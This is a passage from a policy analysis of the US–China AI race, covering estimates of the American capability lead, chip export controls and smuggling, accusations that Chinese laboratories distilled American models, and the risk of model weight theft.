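GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model for hacking until then. K3 was clearly better, but on both tests it was closer to GLM-5.2 than to the leading American models.

The testers called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited them to some of their usual tests, and ten attempts at one network is a small sample. But chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between none and 20 out of 41. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers cannot do. That is the right choice for comparing countries, because the developers and the US government could do the same.

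The testers did not convert K3's scores into a lag in months, but UK AISI has estimated the lag for other Chinese models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. In 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. AISI's December comparison of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Claude Mythos 5 again implies a lag of about six months in hacking, twice K3's lag on Artificial Analysis's general index.

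How Moonshot trained K3 is disputed, including which chips it used and whether it distilled American models. The answers would help show whether China could repeat the achievement without American technology, but they don't change how capable the model is.

### The estimates side by side

| Source | Period | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average |
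| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% |
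| UK AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | About 6 months |

Individual experts' estimates mostly fall in the same range. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimates six to eight months, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution six to nine. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a lower estimate of two to three months, quoted in China Daily.

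The percentages measure the gap in capability, so they cannot be compared directly with the estimates in months. They are also hard to compare with each other. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7%, but Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May. Bloomberg's figure fell to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

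Chinese progress explains part of that fall, since K3 and its rivals were much better than the models they replaced. But the gap in percentage scores also shrinks when a test becomes too easy for all the models. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored within three points of each other on every mathematics test, because both got almost everything right. On hacking problems, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%. The apparent size of the gap therefore depends on the choice of tests, ranging from nearly closed on tests like the mathematics ones to enormous on the hacking problems.

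Comparing dates is more informative because it measures a model against others on the same test, whatever the test's difficulty. This method suggests a US lead of about six months for released models in late 2026. That is slightly less than the average since 2023, but choosing another method would change the estimate by much more.

### Compute advantage

The American lead in compute is much larger. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak operations per second by the peak for the H100, a standard Nvidia chip. This measure ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips, so two countries with the same total may not be able to do the same work.

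Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven times. Such figures can differ a lot and still be correct, because some analysts count the chips a country's companies own and others count the chips they can use, including rented ones. Among individual developers, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

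A lead in compute does not produce a proportional lead in model quality or in months. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, yet K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but later developers do benefit from improved training methods.

A compute advantage may still help predict the future lead, because developers need chips for experiments as well as training. In November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

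### Which way the errors run

When developers train their models towards public tests, the scores rise more than the models' ability. All developers have a reason to do this, so it distorts the comparison only if one side does it more. Epoch AI thinks makers of open-weight models probably do, because their models tend to perform worse on private tests. If so, public tests make the American lead look smaller than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag differed by six months between DeepSeek's choice of tests and CAISI's, which is as long as the whole lead by most estimates.

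Few tests measure whether a model can work alone for many hours, and this too probably makes the US lead look smaller than it is. On UK AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

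Some features of the tests favour American models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which it says probably led it to underestimate them slightly. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, regardless of price. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would not help if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step, but in tasks where one lucky attempt is enough, equal spending would reduce the American lead.

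The largest unknown is how capable the companies' unreleased models are. If American laboratories typically finished a model four months before releasing it, and Chinese ones two months before, a six-month lead in released models would be a real lead of eight months. American companies certainly have stronger unreleased models, such as those behind the mathematical results of December 2026. Moonshot, by contrast, let the public use K3 on the day it announced the model. But if Chinese laboratories are starting to withhold their best models, as Anthropic says they are, the lead in released models could grow while the real lead stayed the same.

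## Computing power and chip export controls

The argument for racing assumes that the United States can keep or widen its lead. Washington's main tool for this is export controls, because American companies and their suppliers in allied countries make nearly all the best AI chips. The controls have left China short of chips, but evasion has been widespread. People disagree about whether the controls will hold China back for long or push it to manage without American technology.

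### What a shortage of chips means

Suppose 20,000 chips could train a large model in ten weeks. A Chinese laboratory with one eleventh as many chips would need more than two years for the same training run. It could shorten the run by taking chips from other work, but it needs those chips to test new methods on small models and to serve customers, whose agents may work for hours on a single request.

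Serving customers also depends on memory, because the chips have to read the model's weights for each token they write. According to *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum, Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.2 terabytes a second. Eight of these chips have just enough memory to hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. If the model used all its weights for every token, reading them would take about 0.04 seconds, which would limit a single answer to about 25 tokens a second, however quickly the chips did the arithmetic. The chips can serve many users with each reading, but slow memory still limits how fast each user gets an answer.

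Very few companies can make the best chips or the equipment for them. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The finest circuits call for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines and must expose each of the finest layers several times. Each exposure costs money and can introduce faults. If each of ten extra exposures spoiled 3% of the chips, the factory would lose about a quarter of them.

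The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which TSMC has mass-produced since 2018. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* finds that Beijing has been unable to reduce its dependence on foreign lithography.

Another bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all of it. Anthropic says that China cannot make it at scale. Futurum puts China only one generation behind, because the Chinese company CXMT is shipping the equivalent in 2026 of what SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. Both could be right, since a company can master a product before it can mass-produce it. Each Ascend 910C uses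 eight stacks, so two million of these chips would need 16 million stacks.

### From the first controls to the Shenzhen summit

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips to all of China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The original rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but almost as much processing power as the chips they replaced.

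In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the limit on connection speed. The new rules also added restrictions on chipmaking equipment (National Law Review, 2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

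In its last days, the Biden administration issued its most far-reaching controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Chipmakers and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

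Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration required licences to export it to China, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there in exchange for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has over six times the H20's peak processing power.

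On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The rule in the Federal Register requires an outside laboratory to check the chips before they leave the United States. Buyers must screen their customers, and applicants must list remote users from China and seven other places. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China also may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

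On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for China, BIS introduced a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. BIS wanted to stop these companies from getting round the limits through "remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

Under the rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, except for qualifying American customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies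 on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Training the large model in the earlier example on that many chips would take about five years. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so several separate centres could still serve many Chinese users. They would be poorly suited to training, though, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

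*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Press reports had accused the department of ignoring smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. The Commerce and Justice departments had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 as part of an inquiry into chips diverted to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which draws on CNN. Huang was back at Nvidia by early December.

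### How much Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match those in the Council on Foreign Relations study, which makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire of the Council explains that he multiplies the number of chips by their quality because a country can, within limits, make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

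Huawei's share is projected to halve in 2027 even though its number of chips doubles. This would require Nvidia's output of compute to grow about fourfold in a year, and by more if Huawei's chips improve. That growth depends on Nvidia delivering on its product plans. If Nvidia's output only doubled, Huawei's share would stay at about 4%, which is still very small.

The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which converts production into equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. Perry World House gives an even lower figure.

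| Source | Huawei's output | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips in 2026 | Nvidia | 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 4 million chips in 2027 | Nvidia | 2% |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 | All US production | 1–2% |
| Perry World House | 750,000 of its newest chips in a year | US competitors | Under 1% |

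The estimates differ partly because Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so total American production is larger than Nvidia's. None of the estimates measures China's share of the world's compute. China has other chipmakers, a stock of older Nvidia chips and a supply of new ones from abroad, while Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States.

This is why estimates of the American advantage in usable compute are lower than these percentages suggest. Anthropic cites an estimate of roughly 11 times if Washington tightens China's access to American compute. It attributes the number to "one study" and gives neither the year nor the method. The figure is plausible next to Dan Wang's estimate of about seven times, but it is much less informative than the Huawei comparison because Anthropic does not state the assumptions behind it.

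### Smuggling, renting and licensed sales

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs about $400,000, those servers would hold roughly 50,000 chips. This is only one case, and prosecutors have yet to prove it.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would be 750,000 to a million chips.

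Some of the evidence of smuggling comes from public trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this difference is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but those in the Indonesian and Malaysian data average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers. They probably don't contain licensed H200s, which must first pass through a laboratory in the United States. The statistics make large-scale smuggling likely, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure also relies on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

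Renting computing power used to be easier and mostly legal. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

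The most prominent accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, from Nvidia's banned Blackwell line, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), but Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Huang disagreed with the allegation.

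Kratsios's word "likely" leaves open whether Moonshot trained K3 on those chips or used them for something else. Whether Moonshot acted legally also depends on how it got access to them. BIS had confirmed on 31 May that a Chinese company needs a licence to obtain such servers, even through a foreign subsidiary (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). If Moonshot only rented time on a Thai company's servers, BIS's long-standing advice suggests that this was legal. According to the November rule, some earlier arrangements of this kind were already unlawful, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable.

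Companies reacted quickly to the crackdown. A week before the rule, Nvidia had already imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Nanos and colleagues cite Korean reporting that Nvidia later told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. By SemiAnalysis's count, customers and suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). The firm expects Chinese laboratories to move their training home and serve users from abroad. It also notes a remaining gap that lets Chinese companies build data centres inside the United States and use them from China.

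Licensed sales could matter even more. A House committee found that the US government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline of 19 November listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. A B300 has at most about four times the processing power of an H200, so if the chips were all H200s, they would match at least about 225,000 B300s. That is more compute than the Institute for Progress's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output. But some of the approved chips may be weaker than H200s, and some may never be delivered. In May Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei and told investors to expect nothing from future approvals, according to Forkast, a news site.

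Washington has been restricting the rental of American chips while approving sales of some of them. CNN reported that the administration was divided over overseas chip sales, so the combination may be a compromise rather than a strategy. One defense of it is that an H200 is weaker than a Blackwell chip, and each sale may take a customer from Huawei. The risk is that Chinese laboratories gain compute now while Huawei improves anyway.

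### Whether the controls will backfire

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a large home market, which China's industrial policy could not create. Before 2022, Chinese laboratories had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker hardware and unfamiliar software. Now they have to, and their orders and complaints help Huawei improve. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a large model can be trained entirely on Chinese chips. Bernstein Research forecasts, according to Forkast, that Chinese companies will supply 55% of China's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that production will exceed demand by 2028.

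However, a rising Chinese share doesn't necessarily mean rising output. Suppose China used 100 AI chips a year and made 17 of them. If controls cut imports from 83 chips to 14, the Chinese share would rise to 55% even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before, and China's total supply would fall by more than two thirds. Bernstein does expect Chinese production to grow, but its percentages cannot show whether China is catching up with American production.

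Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient, since it started Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before the controls. This shows that Washington didn't create the ambition, but the controls may still have helped it along by giving Chinese chipmakers good customers that years of subsidies might not have won.

Critics also argue that the chip shortage makes Chinese laboratories more inventive, as the efficiency of Moonshot's Kimi models suggests. The shortage also gives companies a reason to release open weights. A laboratory without enough chips to serve customers around the world can still win users if they run its models on their own hardware, including American chips that the laboratory could not buy.

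Anthropic answers that better methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it. Suppose the United States has 11 times as much compute and a Chinese laboratory finds a method that makes each chip 2.5 times as useful. The effective advantage falls to 4.4 times, but returns to 11 if American laboratories adopt the method. Finding such methods also takes experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. This reply is convincing as long as ideas spread quickly in both directions. It is weaker if the best discoveries come from experiments that need little compute, or if laboratories can keep their methods secret.

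A simple calculation gives an idea of what a compute advantage is worth. If effective compute at the frontier, counting both chips and methods, grows by a factor of *g* a year, a country with *R* times less compute lags by

ln *R* / ln *g* years.

With tenfold annual growth, a round figure for recent years, a sevenfold disadvantage means a lag of about ten months. The measured lead in released models is closer to six months, so Chinese laboratories seem to make up several months through efficiency, copying, distillation or concentrating their compute on a few models. Raising the American advantage from sevenfold to elevenfold would add only two or three months, and a two-year lag would require a hundredfold advantage. On these assumptions, closing the gaps in chip controls would not by itself produce the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, which helps explain why it also wants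 action against distillation.

Nvidia would profit from looser export controls, and Anthropic from tighter ones. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had taken customers from Nvidia and spurred on its Chinese rivals. Anthropic says that officials and state media are the main voices in China calling the controls futile, while executives at Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage of compute. One executive called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These complaints are good evidence that the controls are hurting Chinese laboratories now, because the executives gain little by admitting the shortage to customers and investors.

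Some American critics who don't sell chips also oppose wider controls. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that extending them to third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the world market. A customer in Malaysia or Brazil who has to wait for an American licence has a new reason to consider Huawei's chips, even if they are worse.

Beijing condemns the controls as a misuse of national security. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The ministry also promised to take any necessary countermeasures, *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports. Yet Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Beijing seems willing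 to accept less computing power now to reduce its future dependence on American chips.

Whether chip export controls make sense depends on which period matters more. They can slow China for several years but also help it build a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. People who expect transformative AI by 2028 have good reason to accept that tradeoff. For those who expect it around 2050, a few months' advantage in the 2020s is worth much less, and a self-sufficient China with world-class chipmakers would be a serious drawback.

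The two views can be tested after the deadline of 17 February 2027. If the controls work as their supporters hope, the lag of Chinese models that begin training after that date should grow, perhaps to nine months or more by early 2028. If the critics are right, the lag should stay near six months or shrink. CAISI's private tests and long agent tasks would be the best measures of it. Smuggling could distort the result by keeping up China's actual chip supply. American laboratories' use of AI in research could also distort it, because it might widen the lead even without export controls.

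Comparing Chinese models with each other would avoid much of this difficulty. If models trained on Huawei's chips matched those trained on Nvidia's at similar cost, the controls would have lost most of their effect, regardless of the size of the American lead. Black-market prices would reveal such a change sooner. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could sell them a good substitute.

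## Distillation and theft of American models

Export controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train strong models, but these laboratories can also learn from American models. They can train on a model's answers, or steal its weights or the methods behind it. American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of collecting answers on an enormous scale. How much this has helped China is much less certain, and that affects how far the United States could extend its lead by stopping the practice.

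### How distillation works

In the classic form of distillation, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". For a language model, the loss at each token is

−Σ *qᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *qᵢ* is the probability the teacher gives to token *i* and *pᵢ* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives one word 60%, a second 30% and a third 10%. The student learns all three figures at once, including that the second word would have been a reasonable choice.

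Customers of closed models usually see only the text the model produces. A student model trained on that text learns which word the teacher wrote but not how likely the alternatives were, so it needs more examples. These examples are still much better training material than most of the internet, because they include worked solutions, functioning code and completed tasks.

Companies routinely and uncontroversially distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing systems, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

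Distillation cannot replace most of pre-training. If 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the 20 trillion for the large model in the earlier example. The student's developer still needs a good base model and the chips to train it and serve it to customers.

The later stages of training use far fewer examples, but good ones are expensive if human experts have to write them. A strong teacher model can produce them quickly. It can also score the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning when no software can check the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

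A laboratory can distil a model only after gaining access to it. Distillation therefore helps the laboratory stay close behind the model's developer, but overtaking that developer requires other methods.

### What Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much larger campaign by Alibaba.

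| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

Anthropic could count the exchanges and accounts in its own records, but it had to infer who was behind them from internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical traces. Some of this evidence sounds strong. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But outsiders cannot check the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

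Anthropic also concludes that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. Its records are weaker evidence for this, because they show what the laboratories collected but not how much it improved their models. DeepSeek is the best known of the three laboratories in the February disclosure, yet it accounted for under 1% of the exchanges. It may have relied more on models from other companies. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models (Defense One, 2026).

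According to Anthropic, Alibaba went beyond distillation and used Claude to develop its training environments and research new model designs. A company that could not train on Claude's answers would still benefit in this way if its engineers could use Claude as an assistant.

### What the US government alleges

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". In it, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. He named no companies. He also acknowledged that the resulting models lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

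In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation and called it the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They based this claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a vast number of answers from another model and still get most of its own model's ability from elsewhere.

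The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights. These mistakes do not refute the main accusation, which agrees with what the companies report, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

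The agencies think the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, which is different from ordering them. In the documents that Reuters reviewed, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but does not tell companies to distil American models.

When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

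### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The same month, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and the September advisory repeated the charge. China rejected the charge and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 had become public only about two weeks before K3. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. The short gap is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 mainly from Fable 5, since pre-training alone takes weeks or months, but it does not rule out a last round of training on Fable 5's answers. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within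 a day suggests that a laboratory with a working system could collect such answers quickly.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites as evidence that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its language resembles Fable 5's. The first point is weak, because the internet is full of Claude's answers and Moonshot may have trained on earlier Claude models. A close resemblance to Fable 5 in particular would be harder to explain in these ways, but it would not show how much of K3's ability comes from Fable 5.

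People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "IP theft". According to Shen, several AI experts objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a matter for a civil lawsuit, but using stolen payment cards to open accounts is fraud regardless of the outputs' legal status.

### How much of China's progress it explains

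A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut instead of investing in their own data.

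The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on the issue on 16 April 2026, entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified that the campaigns were serious but did "not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to innovations that Chinese laboratories had published and American researchers had recognised.

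DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the computation a language model needs to process long texts. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion comparisons. If the model selects 2,000 relevant earlier tokens for each token, it needs about 200 million full comparisons. Z.AI has adopted DeepSeek's method. Moonshot developed another design that handles up to a million tokens with much less compute and memory, and it built Kimi K2 Thinking to store weights as four-bit numbers. At four bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, half as much as at eight.

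Chinese researchers could not have copied these designs from Claude's answers, which do not reveal how a model works inside. The designs mostly save compute, while distillation mostly adds skills, so the two complement each other. It is hard to give distillation a percentage of the credit because a weak base model would learn less from the same answers, and a strong one might need fewer.

Z.AI provides some early evidence of what would happen if distillation stopped. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused a delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, until the new chip rule threatened to push it into 2027.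 The safeguards seem to have delayed the model by weeks rather than many months, but this evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model. The safeguards may also have made GLM-5.5 less capable, an effect the delay does not measure.

Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion weights, match the performance of models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI will have offset part of the loss through its own research.

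The earlier calculation of what compute is worth suggests a rough upper limit on the effect of distillation. A sevenfold compute disadvantage should put China about ten months behind, but the measured lag is about six. If distillation explained the whole difference, ending it would lengthen the American lead to about ten months. Also raising the compute advantage to elevenfold would bring the lead to about twelve and a half months, barely within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. Chinese laboratories' own methods surely explain some of the difference, so the actual gain from ending distillation would probably be smaller.

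### Stolen weights and stolen secrets

Stealing a model's weights would give a rival far more than distillation can. A trillion weights at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. The rival would get all the model's abilities at once, including those nobody had thought to ask about. It could run the model without paying for answers or risking a ban, and train away the safeguards. It could also distil the model by the classic method, because it would have the probability the model gives to every possible next token. It could steal unreleased models too, which outsiders cannot distil.

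A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would soon need a newer model because the stolen one would not improve by itself. If the United States were eight months ahead, a theft could erase the lead immediately, but most of it would return within eight months unless the thief stole again or used the model to speed up its own research.

Research secrets take up less space than model weights and can stay useful longer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method that makes each chip 2.5 times as useful is worth nearly five months of progress. An employee could steal such a method by memorizing it. In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that a jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken confidential documents about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies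 in China.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers a company could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
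| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

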